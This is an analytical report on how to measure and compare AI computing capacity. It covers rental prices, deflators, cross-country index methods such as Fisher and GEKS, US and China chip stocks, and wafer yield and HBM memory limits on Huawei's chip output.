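The usual reply, which Pakes also makes, is that a price index does not need the coefficients to mean anything. The regression only has to predict what a product with given characteristics would cost in another period. Buyers given enough extra money to cover that predicted price can buy the same characteristics as before, and they may do better by choosing something else. Reviewing this work in *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) notes that the hedonic index gives an upper bound on the true change in the cost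 of living but does not measure it. The reply also has practical support. For personal computers, Pakes found steep hedonic price declines in every year, while matched-model indexes showed no fall on average.

This reply works better for hedonic price indexes than for quality weights. A steady markup largely cancels out in a deflator, which compares similar products at two dates. But a quality weight compares different products at one date, so it includes any difference between their markups.

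### Rental prices

Hourly cloud rental prices have some advantages over purchase prices. Old chips have a current rental price as long as someone rents them, and customers can often switch between chips from one week to the next. Rental prices also suit capacity measures better, because capacity is about the work a chip does now, while a purchase price includes what the buyer expects the chip to earn for years.

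Economists connect the two prices through the user cost of capital:

yearly rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected yearly fall in price)

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) applies this relationship to AI capital. The preliminary draft prints the last term with a minus sign, but its definitions give a plus. Suppose an H100 costs $25,600, the owner needs a 10% return, the chip loses 10% of its value a year through wear, and chip prices fall 30% a year. The owner must charge 50% of the purchase price each year, or $12,800, which is $1.46 an hour before electricity and other running costs. If chip prices fell only 10% a year, the owner would need to charge only $0.88 an hour. So two chips with the same purchase price can have different rental prices if one will become obsolete sooner.

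The most careful official attempt to adjust rental prices for quality, a 2023 Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Steven Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan, had mixed results. It covered non-AI cloud computers rented out by Amazon, Microsoft and Google between 2017 and 2019. Sawyer and O'Bryan regressed the log of the hourly price on memory, storage, operating system and measures of processor performance, using two neighboring quarters at a time. For Amazon, six of the eight regressions gave a price change of exactly zero, because no service entered or left. The other two gave a fall of about 3% and a rise of about 7%, both within the margin of error.

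The regressions explained 93% or more of the variation in prices, but their coefficients were unstable. The coefficient on Amazon's own performance score was 1.93 in mid-2017 and −0.79 by early 2019. In the last regressions for Microsoft, a processor with a 10% higher base frequency would rent for 36% less, other things equal. One cause was that each company used only a few processor models, and Google used just one in each region. The accelerator market has the same problem. Sawyer and O'Bryan conclude that the method is workable for a price index, where the time dummy matters more than the other coefficients. A quality weight, however, needs those coefficients, or at least the price ratios they predict.

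The rental price of an AI chip can depend more on the seller than on the chip. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an H100 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies and about $7 to $11 from the largest ones. Part of the difference may pay for support, security and other services. An analyst who took the H100's price from a large company and the B200's from a specialist could conclude that the B200 is worse than the H100, the chip it replaced.

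Prices from a single seller avoid this problem. At Microsoft's list prices in March 2025, a machine with eight H100s cost about three times as much to rent as one with eight A100s. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, so the implied elasticity is about 0.95, close to the value of one that H100e assumes. In the database tests in *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye*, however, the A100 machine did 1.72 times as much work per dollar, so the H100 machine was only about 1.7 times as fast. The H100's higher price probably reflects demand from AI companies, which use its arithmetic units much more fully than a database does.

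Several companies now publish GPU rental indexes. dxFeed, a financial data company, announced that Silicon Data's H100 and A100 indexes were available on Refinitiv, a platform for investors. The ratio of the two indexes would give a running estimate of the chips' relative quality weight, although Silicon Data's method is proprietary. Open data can be sparse. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) uses price quotes for five GPU models from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, averaging about five valid quotes per model per day over 381 days. Its reference price is the median of at least three quotes. The prices of machines that never appeared in the data are unknown, so the benchmark cannot be tested against a true price.

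The hourly rate may also become less informative. *Agora* (2025) surveys ten cloud providers and describes a shift from flat hourly rental toward per-second billing, extra charges for faster responses, and per-token prices. A customer who pays per token may not know which chip produced the output.

### Rental prices as weights for US compute

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use rental rates to weight chips in a national total. They start from the electricity that American AI data centers use, work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply those hours by the lowest contract rental rate available for that type. They keep the rate the same in every year.

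| Year | Compute at fixed rental rates ($ billion) | Compute (million H100e) | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | 1.09 | 33,900 |
| 2024 | 90.5 | 3.41 | 26,500 |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 10.7 | 20,500 |

Korinek and McKelvey's dollar column is a quantity index weighted by rental prices, a form of direct valuation, although they treat it as nominal spending. Each chip's rental rate is fixed, so the column grows only when chips run for more hours or better chips replace worse ones. By this measure, US compute grew 5.9-fold in two years, compared with 9.8-fold in H100e for the same chips and hours.

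Korinek and McKelvey say that H100e probably understates progress because it ignores better memory and faster links. Rental prices should include the value of both, so it is surprising that they show slower growth than H100e. Newer chips must rent for less per unit of speed than older ones. Some of that difference may reflect limits on how much of the newer chips' peak speed customers can use. Some may come from applying one fixed rate to each chip, even though an old chip's rent normally falls once a better one arrives.

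### Deflating investment in AI

National accounts already convert spending into quantities, so they could be a simpler source of quality-adjusted compute, but Soto and colleagues point out that the US accounts have no separate line for AI. The accounts group spending on AI servers with office computers, and analysts estimate the AI part by assuming that the rest continued on its pre-2023 trend.

The official deflators for these categories have barely changed. The price index for computers was 95.7 in 2021 and 95.3 in 2025, according to *Gross domestic purchases* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database. The index for business investment in computers and related equipment rose 5% between early 2025 and early 2026, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. Bontadini and colleagues find that no official deflator captures the falling price of AI capital.

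At Epoch AI's central prices, a company that spent $10 billion on H100s in 2024 and $10 billion on GB200s in 2025 would have bought about 355,000 chips the first year and 269,000 the second.

| Method | Change in quantity |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | −24% |
| Spending deflated by the official computer index | about 0% |
| Spending deflated by the price of an H100 | +10% |
| H100e | +90% |

Using 2025 prices as quality weights also gives the third row. Each GB200 counts as 1.45 H100s, so 269,000 of them equal about 391,000 H100s, 10% more than the company bought in 2024. The GB200 represents very little progress under price weights because Nvidia charged nearly as much for the H100 in 2025 as in 2024.

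Without a suitable deflator, other publishers report spending unadjusted for chip quality. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts AI spending with the US consumer price index. The adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought, and Our World in Data says they do not measure how much AI hardware was purchased. Epoch AI reports AI investment as a share of GDP in nominal dollars and notes that real growth is larger because chips and servers keep improving.

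Some economists deflate AI services instead of hardware, which counts progress in models as well as in chips. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of performance and find that the effective price falls 94% a year, a 16-fold annual gain in output per dollar. Zhu regresses the posted prices of hundreds of models on a capability scale and finds a fall of about 40% a year, or a 1.7-fold gain. Zhu's estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on the benchmarks and the treatment of measurement error, while a matched-model index of the same prices falls only 7%. These deflators can't be used to compare countries' chips, because a better model would raise a country's measured compute even if it installed no new chips.

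## Whose weights should be used when countries own different chips?

Measured by peak speed, the United States has about eleven times as much AI compute as China gets from legal Nvidia imports and Huawei, but only about four times as much measured by memory bandwidth. Both ratios use the same chip counts, and they differ because China owns many chips with fast memory but low arithmetic speed.

Economists already faced this problem when they compared living standards across countries. If people in one country mostly eat rice and people in another mostly eat bread, comparing how much they eat requires a price for each food, and prices differ between the two countries.

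### Two countries, two sets of prices

Suppose countries A and B each own two kinds of chip, one fast at arithmetic and one with fast memory.

| | Number in A | Price in A | Number in B | Price in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic chip | 800 | $20,000 | 100 | $40,000 |
| Memory chip | 200 | $15,000 | 400 | $10,000 |

At A's prices, A's chips are worth $19 million and B's are worth $8 million, so A has 2.4 times B's compute capacity. At B's prices, A's chips are worth $34 million and B's are still worth $8 million, so A has 4.25 times B's capacity.

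Neither country's prices have a better claim to be the right ones, so statisticians usually take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which they call the Fisher index:

Fisher index = √(2.375 × 4.25) = 3.2

An ordinary average would make A 3.3 times as large as B, but the result depends on which country's size is divided by the other's. Averaging B's size relative to A's (0.42 and 0.24) gives 0.33, which implies that A is only 3.0 times as large. The geometric mean gives 3.2 for A relative to B and the exact reciprocal for B relative to A.

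Each country looks larger at the other's prices. A's total is 4.25 times B's at B's prices but 2.4 times B's at A's prices. This happens because buyers choose more of whatever is cheap where they live, so a country's own prices give little weight to the things it has most of. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after an economic historian who studied it in Soviet machinery output.

The effect depends on why prices differ. If B's companies did mostly arithmetic, they might bid up the price of arithmetic chips and still own more of them than A does. Each country would then own relatively more of the chips that are expensive there, so it would look larger at its own prices than at the other's.

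### How the International Comparison Program handles many countries

The largest effort of this kind is the International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates. *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts* (Deaton and Heston, 2010) explains that the ICP collects prices around the world and turns them into purchasing power parities (PPPs). A PPP is the amount of local currency needed to buy as much as one unit of a reference currency, usually the dollar. Dividing a country's spending by its PPP gives the volume it bought, just as dividing by a price index does for one country over time.

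The World Bank's *Measuring the Real Size of the World Economy* describes estimates at three levels: the basic heading, the region and the world. A basic heading is the most detailed spending category that many countries can report. Within a heading, statisticians have prices for individual products but usually no spending on each, so they average the prices with a regression called the country-product-dummy method:

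ln p = C + G + e

- C is a coefficient for the country. The difference between two countries' C gives the log of the PPP between them.
- G is a coefficient for the product.

The country-product-dummy method is a time-dummy regression with countries in place of periods. It uses the log of each chip's price in local currency, and it has one coefficient for each product instead of a list of characteristics. If one chip costs 8 yuan in China for every dollar it costs in America, and another costs 10 yuan, the regression gives a purchasing power parity (PPP) of √80, or about 8.9 yuan to the dollar.

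The regression is useful when countries don't all sell the same products. If one chip is sold in America and Malaysia, and another is sold in Malaysia and China, the two chips link America to China even if no chip is sold in both countries.

According to the World Bank's manual for the ICP's 2011 round, *Operational Guidelines and Procedures* (2015), most regions used a version of this regression that gives more weight to products that matter more in a country's spending. Europe, the other OECD countries and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) used a different method. For each pair of countries, it calculates one index from the products typical of the first country and another from those typical of the second, then takes their geometric mean.

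Neither method works for American and Chinese chips, because the two markets have had almost no products in common since the export controls of October 2022. The hedonic version of the regression gets around this by replacing the product coefficients with characteristics:

ln p = C + Σ b x + e

A regression of chip prices on speed and memory doesn't require the H20 and the H100 to be on sale in the same place, because it compares what buyers in each country pay for those characteristics. It assumes that each characteristic has the same coefficient in every country, though, which is probably wrong if computing speed is scarcer in China than in America. In that case a separate regression for each country would be better, but there are too few chip prices to estimate either version.

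Above the basic heading, the statisticians know how much each country spends in each category, so they can calculate a Fisher index for every pair of countries. These indexes are rarely consistent with one another. For example, country A might have 2 times as much as country B, and B might have 3 times as much as country C, but A might have only 5 times as much as C, not 6.

The GEKS method, which takes its name from the statisticians Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc, makes the pairs consistent. It compares A with C by way of every country in the group, including A and C themselves, and takes the geometric mean of the results. Writing F(A, C) for the Fisher index of A relative to C, the three routes are:

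- by way of A: F(A, A) × F(A, C) = 1 × 5 = 5
- by way of B: F(A, B) × F(B, C) = 2 × 3 = 6
- by way of C: F(A, C) × F(C, C) = 5 × 1 = 5

The cube root of 5 × 6 × 5 gives 5.3 for A relative to C. The same steps give 1.88 for A relative to B and 2.82 for B relative to C, and 1.88 × 2.82 is also 5.3.

Making the ratios consistent also makes each one depend on the other countries in the group. Adding a fourth country would change A's lead over C even if neither had bought a chip. The ICP limits this by comparing countries within their own regions first and then linking the regions. Countries that take part in two regions, as Russia, Egypt and Sudan did in 2011, can serve as links. For chips, the equivalent would be a country whose firms freely buy both Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's.

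With only two countries, GEKS gives the same result as the Fisher index, so a comparison of the United States and China doesn't need it, but a ranking that also included Europe, India and the Gulf states would.

### China's chips by speed and by bandwidth

ChinaTalk counted about 3.2 million chips that China had bought legally from Nvidia or Huawei. The table weights each chip in two ways, by peak 8-bit speed and by memory bandwidth, both relative to an H100. The bandwidth weights use the makers' specifications, in terabytes per second: 2.0 for the A100 and A800, 3.35 for the H800, 4.0 for the H20, 1.6 for the 910B and 3.2 for the 910C.

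| Chip | Number | Speed weight | Bandwidth weight | H100s by speed | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 62,000 | 120,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 38,000 | 74,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1 | 1 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
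| Total | 3,181,000 | | | 1,141,000 | 3,003,000 |

China's AI chips are equivalent to 1.1 million H100s when weighted by speed and 3.0 million when weighted by bandwidth. The H20 accounts for 84% of the difference, as it makes up a fifth of the speed total and three fifths of the bandwidth total.

Uncertainty about the chips' specifications has little effect on the totals. Nvidia also sold an A100 with less memory and a bandwidth of about 1.6 trillion bytes a second, but even if every A100 and A800 in China were that version, the bandwidth total would fall by less than 2%.

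These totals leave out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and compute rented abroad, all of which ChinaTalk includes in its total of 2.8 million H100e.

### The American stock

Epoch AI publishes its sales estimates by chip model and quarter, so the same calculation is possible for chips sold outside China. The next table covers those sold from 2022 to late 2025.

| Chips | Number (millions) | H100s by speed (millions) | H100s by bandwidth (millions) |
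|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.54 | 6.41 | 6.06 |
| Google TPUs | 5.66 | 3.10 | 2.51 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.40 | 1.14 | 1.45 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| Total | 16.4 | 16.2 | 16.7 |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions:

- Epoch AI's figures combine the H100 and H200. The table counts two thirds of those sold from mid-2024 as H200s, since one analyst expected them to be the majority. The bandwidth total would be 16.0 million if none were H200s and 17.0 million if all were.
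- The sales table lists 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2, but Epoch AI later cut that to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, and the table uses the lower number.
- For Amazon's older chips the table uses 1 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, which adds about 1% to the total.

Outside China, the choice of weights changes the total by only 3%. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwells count for slightly less under bandwidth weights, and the other chips count for slightly more. Companies that could buy any chip mostly bought ones with roughly the H100's ratio of bandwidth to speed, whereas the H20's ratio is eight times as high.

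Epoch AI's customs shares are the best guide to the American part of this total. They are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, which gives the United States about 80% of the compute outside China. Applying that share to both columns assumes that the other countries own a similar mix of chips.

| Weights | United States (million H100s) | China (million H100s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
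| Peak 8-bit speed | 13.0 | 1.14 | 11.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 13.3 | 3.00 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean of the two | | | 7.1 |

These figures understate the American lead because the Nvidia and Google data stop in October and early November 2025, while the Huawei data run to the end of December. If sales had continued at the same rate, the American totals would be about 15% higher and the ratios would be about 13 and 5.

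### Using each country's own prices

The 7.1 in the table isn't strictly a Fisher index, because speed and bandwidth are two ways of measuring a chip's usefulness, and neither reflects the weights of a particular country. A true Fisher index requires the prices that American and Chinese buyers each pay for speed and bandwidth.

Rough weights can be estimated if a chip's price is the sum of what buyers pay for its speed and its bandwidth. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at about $25,600 and estimates that the H200's better memory adds about $4,000. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100, so an H100's worth of bandwidth costs about $9,200 outside China, and its speed accounts for the other $16,400.

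For China, two chips are enough to solve for two prices, but the answer depends on whether the H20 is paired with the Ascend 910B or the 910C. Epoch AI lists the H20 at $12,000, the 910B at $15,000 and the 910C at $20,000.

| Prices used | An H100's worth of speed | An H100's worth of bandwidth | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside China | $16,400 | $9,200 | 7.2 |
| China, from the H20 and 910C | $16,000 | $8,000 | 7.4 |
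| China, from the H20 and 910B | $36,900 | $5,400 | 9.4 |

The Fisher index is therefore about 7.3 with the 910C and 8.2 with the 910B. The direction fits the Gerschenkron effect, since arithmetic is scarce and highly priced in China but plentiful in the United States. But the evidence is weak because two equations with two unknowns always fit perfectly, export controls and Nvidia's markup distort the prices, and the $4,000 is based on the cost of memory, not on observed sales.

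The narrow range, from 7.2 to 9.4, is also easy to misread. Prices average over everything buyers do with their chips, so price weights hide differences between tasks. For example, the bandwidth a country paid for does not help it train a large model.

### Why better chip counts would not close the gap

Two analysts who agreed on every chip in both countries would still report different ratios if they had different tasks in mind, eleven for training and four for generating text for a few users at a time. ChinaTalk similarly calls H100e a better unit for training strength than for running models.

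Errors in counting chips matter much less than the choice of weights. If H20 sales were at the low end of Epoch AI's range in every quarter, or at the high end in every quarter, China's speed total would change by about 5% and its bandwidth total by at most 16%, whereas changing the weights multiplies the total by 2.6. Better counting alone would lower the speed-weighted ratio from 11.4 to 4.4 only if China had about 12 million uncounted H20s, eight times as many as Nvidia sold there.

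Better counts do affect the overall size of the lead. Smuggled chips are mostly H100s, H200s and Blackwells, which count for about the same under either weighting. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's totals to about 1.8 million and 3.7 million and lowers the ratios to 7.2 and 3.6. The H20 then makes up a smaller share of China's stock, so the two ratios are closer together, but one is still about twice the other.

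Tests of real models can narrow the gap further, but only for the task tested. In the DeepSeek tests with many users, an H20 generated text at about 0.33 times the rate of an H100, and a chip in a GB200 rack at 3.3 to 4.8 times the H100's rate. With those rates as weights for the H20s and Blackwells, and speed weights for everything else, the American lead over China's legal and Huawei chips is between 10 to 1 and 12 to 1. That is close to the speed-weighted ratio, even though generating text is the task where bandwidth is supposed to help China most. The bandwidth-weighted ratio applies to services with few users per chip.

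A country can also give each chip the work that suits it. If Chinese firms used all their H20s for bandwidth-limited work and their other chips for arithmetic-limited work, the H20s would do the work of about 1.8 million H100s and the other chips the work of about 0.9 million, for a total of 2.7 million. American chips doing the same mix of work would match about 14 million H100s, so the American lead would be about five to one. China would need enough bandwidth-limited work to keep 1.5 million H20s busy, and estimates of how many chips each country owns don't measure that.

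## How do chip process, yield and memory supply limit a country's compute output?

A country that cannot buy enough AI chips abroad is limited by how many its own factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese factories could make several times more processors than Huawei will sell this year, but China does not have enough fast memory for them.

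### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmakers build processors on round silicon wafers, usually 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of finished chips is

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of assemblies that work. A standard approximation gives the number of dies from the die's area A in mm²:

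dies per wafer ≈ 67,900 ÷ A − 924 ÷ √(2A)

Here 67,900 is the wafer's usable area, excluding the outer 3 mm as Epoch AI also does. The subtracted term removes incomplete dies at the edge.

Large dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the yield for a die of area A is exp(−D × A). Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, an 800 mm² die from the same line would yield only 12%. By the same formula, the 400 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 would yield about 35%. The 70% is an assumption. True yields for large dies may also be higher, because makers can often still use a defective die by switching off its faulty parts.

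The table compares a TSMC line making Nvidia's B300 with a 7 nm-class line at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, making the Ascend 950. Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, so the TSMC column uses 70%. The Chinese range is based on assuming that 60% to 80% of the phone dies work. The packaging yields are 80% for Huawei, the figure Epoch AI also uses, and an assumed 90% for Nvidia.

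| | TSMC, B300 | SMIC, Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per chip | 2 of about 800 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 62 | 137 |
| Die yield | 70% (50 to 85%) | 35% (23 to 52%) |
| Working dies per wafer | 43 | 48 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 19 | 19 |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| H100e per wafer | 49 (35 to 59) | 10 (6 to 15) |

Both lines get about 19 chips from a wafer, but the TSMC wafer provides about five times as much compute.

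Yield also explains why Huawei's new chip, the 950, is slower than the older Ascend 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm². At the same defect density, only 18% of those dies would work, and a wafer would provide about 5 chips, or 4 H100e, less than half of what a wafer of 950s provides. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire interprets the 950's lower speed as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. These yield estimates are consistent with that, but also with Huawei sensibly choosing to give up speed per chip for more compute per wafer.

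### Which input runs out first

A finished chip needs dies, packaging capacity and memory, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. Suppose TSMC had used all of its 2025 output of 5 nm-class wafers, about 2.2 million by Epoch AI's estimate, to make B300s.

Nvidia packages its chips with CoWoS, a TSMC process that mounts the dies and memory on a second wafer. A B300's two dies and eight memory stacks cover at least 2,570 mm², so about 13 fit on each packaging wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 of these wafers in 2025, about 59% of the supply, which implies a total of about 640,000. It also estimates that world sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were $35 billion. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, which cost about $4,300 at $15 a gigabyte.

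Suppose a Chinese production line starts 20,000 wafers a month and makes only the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, which needs four HBM stacks per chip. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

| Input | Most B300s it allows, 2025 | Most 950DTs it allows, 2026 |
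|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 42 million | 4.6 million |
| Packaging | 7.5 million | no public figure |
| Memory | 7.3 million | 0.4 million |

In both cases dies are plentiful, and memory is the tightest limit among the inputs with known figures. World memory supply would have allowed about 18 million H100e of B300s, while CXMT's supply allows about 0.2 million H100e of 950DTs.

The scarcest input can change quickly. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% to 99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. After TSMC expanded that capacity, the four companies' share fell to about 85%, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose to 97% by the end of 2025. They used only about 10% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that year, so a forecast based only on wafers would have missed the shortage.

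### What wafer capacity leaves out

National statistics on chipmaking usually give capacity in wafers of a standard size. TrendForce, a market research company, reports 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month for SMIC in the second quarter of 2026, and 508,000 for its Chinese rival Hua Hong. An 8-inch (200 mm) wafer has (200 ÷ 300)², or 0.44, times the area of a 300 mm wafer, so SMIC's capacity is equivalent to about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives TSMC's capacity as about 1.3 million wafers a month. If those are 300 mm wafers, the unit TSMC uses in its own reports, SMIC has about 38% of TSMC's capacity.

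That comparison is correct for area and nearly useless for AI compute. It counts a wafer of the newest processors the same as a wafer of simple power-control chips. Only a small part of SMIC's capacity can make AI chips, and estimates of that part differ by more than a factor of two:

- Patel and colleagues expected at least 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
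- SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put SMIC's 2025 capacity at nearly 50,000.
- KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, relaying a Nikkei report from February 2026, gives the whole country less than 20,000.

Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with actual output, since the Nikkei figure refers to output.

A better statistic would multiply area by two more factors:

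quality-adjusted wafers = 300 mm equivalents × relative yield × relative transistor density

Relative yield is the share of the wafer that ends up in working dies, compared with a reference line. In the example, SMIC gets about 19,000 mm² of working silicon from a wafer and TSMC about 34,000 mm², a ratio of 0.56. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per mm², compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P, the process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. The density ratio is therefore 0.50. If the N3P line has the same 70% yield, one SMIC wafer provides 0.28 times as many working transistors as an N3P wafer.

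This is probably too generous to SMIC. The chip-by-chip calculation made a SMIC wafer worth only about 0.2 of a TSMC wafer, and the B300 uses an older and less dense process than N3P. Besides transistor density, a chip's speed depends on how its designers use the transistors and how fast they switch. Epoch AI notes that Huawei used part of the 950's area for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

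A measure of compute output could also adjust for power efficiency where electricity is scarce. Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws about twice as much power per unit of peak speed as Nvidia's rack, so halving the value of a Chinese wafer would make sense if electricity limited China's AI industry, but not while China has power to spare.

### The price of identical wafers in China and Taiwan

Market prices are another way to weight wafers. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, used 6,916 responses from 2004 to 2010 to a trade association's survey of companies that buy wafers from contract manufacturers. The responses cover about a fifth of the world's contract-made wafers. Each gives the price, the country of the factory, and the wafer's size, number of layers and line width (the smallest feature the factory can make).

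Chinese wafers were 25.7% cheaper than Taiwanese ones on average, partly because Chinese factories made more of the older types. The gap was 17% after a hedonic regression controlled for wafer characteristics and order size.

A 17% discount on a technically identical wafer could mean worse service and reliability, or just a better deal. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels separated the two by tracking prices over time. Changing suppliers is expensive because a set of masks, which carry a chip's pattern, cost more than $1 million and would not work in another company's factory. New suppliers therefore had to offer discounts to win customers. Most designs last five years or less, so after five years nearly every customer has chosen between the same established suppliers. Any remaining price gap should reflect quality.

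The price gap narrowed, and five years after the last supplier entered the market for a given type of wafer, the Chinese price was 0.915 of the Taiwanese price. That ratio is the quality weight, so a Chinese wafer counted as 8.5% less than a Taiwanese wafer with the same specifications. The average Chinese price was 0.83 of the Taiwanese price, so buyers paid about 9% less for the same quality (0.83 ÷ 0.915 = 0.91).

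The result also changes the measured price trend. A standard matched-model index fell 10.5% a year, while an index that included the savings from moving to cheaper suppliers fell 11.4%. The main objection is that Chinese factories may have improved over those five years, in which case the 0.915 overstates their initial quality. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels found little sign of this in yield data, and they show that if the factories did improve, the true index would probably lie between the two indexes.

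The 0.915 figure does not apply to AI chips, because the newest wafers in the survey were 45 nm and the method works only when customers can choose between countries. US rules bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, so SMIC's prices for 7 nm wafers are weak evidence of how buyers would compare the two foundries.

Wafer prices also vary less between generations than wafer area or transistor count. In the same regressions, a 300 mm wafer cost 1.96 times as much as a 200 mm wafer but had 2.25 times the area. A 65 nm wafer cost about twice as much as a 180 nm wafer but held nearly eight times as many transistors, assuming transistors shrank in proportion to line width.

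### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Huawei's past production is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because many of the parts came from abroad. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that China also bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the December 2024 announcement of US restrictions and their enforcement. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips.

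Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its forecast for that year adds up the output that each source of memory allows. The last column uses the same H100e weights as before.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 390,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 125,000 |
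| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would provide 23 million H100e, 26 times as much as Huawei's. Huawei's share is at most 6% across Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would take about 55,000 wafers at the yields above, or 4,600 a month. That is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of China's advanced capacity, so the dispute over how many wafers SMIC can make hardly affects the forecast for 2026.

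In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, a chip for reading prompts, a task that depends less on bandwidth. Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI forecasts 750,000 chips, so the prediction was about right for chips with HBM.

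The Chinese HBM figure is the least certain entry in the table. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping it without naming its source. Without the 240,000 chips in that entry, Huawei's output would be about 14% lower.

Writing after the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, McGuire multiplied assumed chip numbers by the specifications on each company's roadmap. He used one set of assumptions he considered realistic and another he considered very aggressive.

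| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case (millions) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case the share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. The lowest public estimate for 2025 was the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, and McGuire described the 800,000 in his aggressive case as double the highest. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now also 800,000, so the aggressive case is the better guide to that year. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million falls midway between his median and aggressive cases.

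Huawei's share falls in this forecast even as its output rises fivefold, because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster. Both analyses use peak speed, so they understate Huawei's position for work limited by memory bandwidth.

### Memory supply after 2026

Epoch AI also modeled Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, to estimate what China could sustain without stockpiles or smuggling. The model uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus all the output of XMC, a smaller maker. The table shows the ratio of Nvidia's figure to Huawei's.

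| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM (gigabytes) | 73 | 11 |
| Peak compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Total peak compute | nearly 200 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

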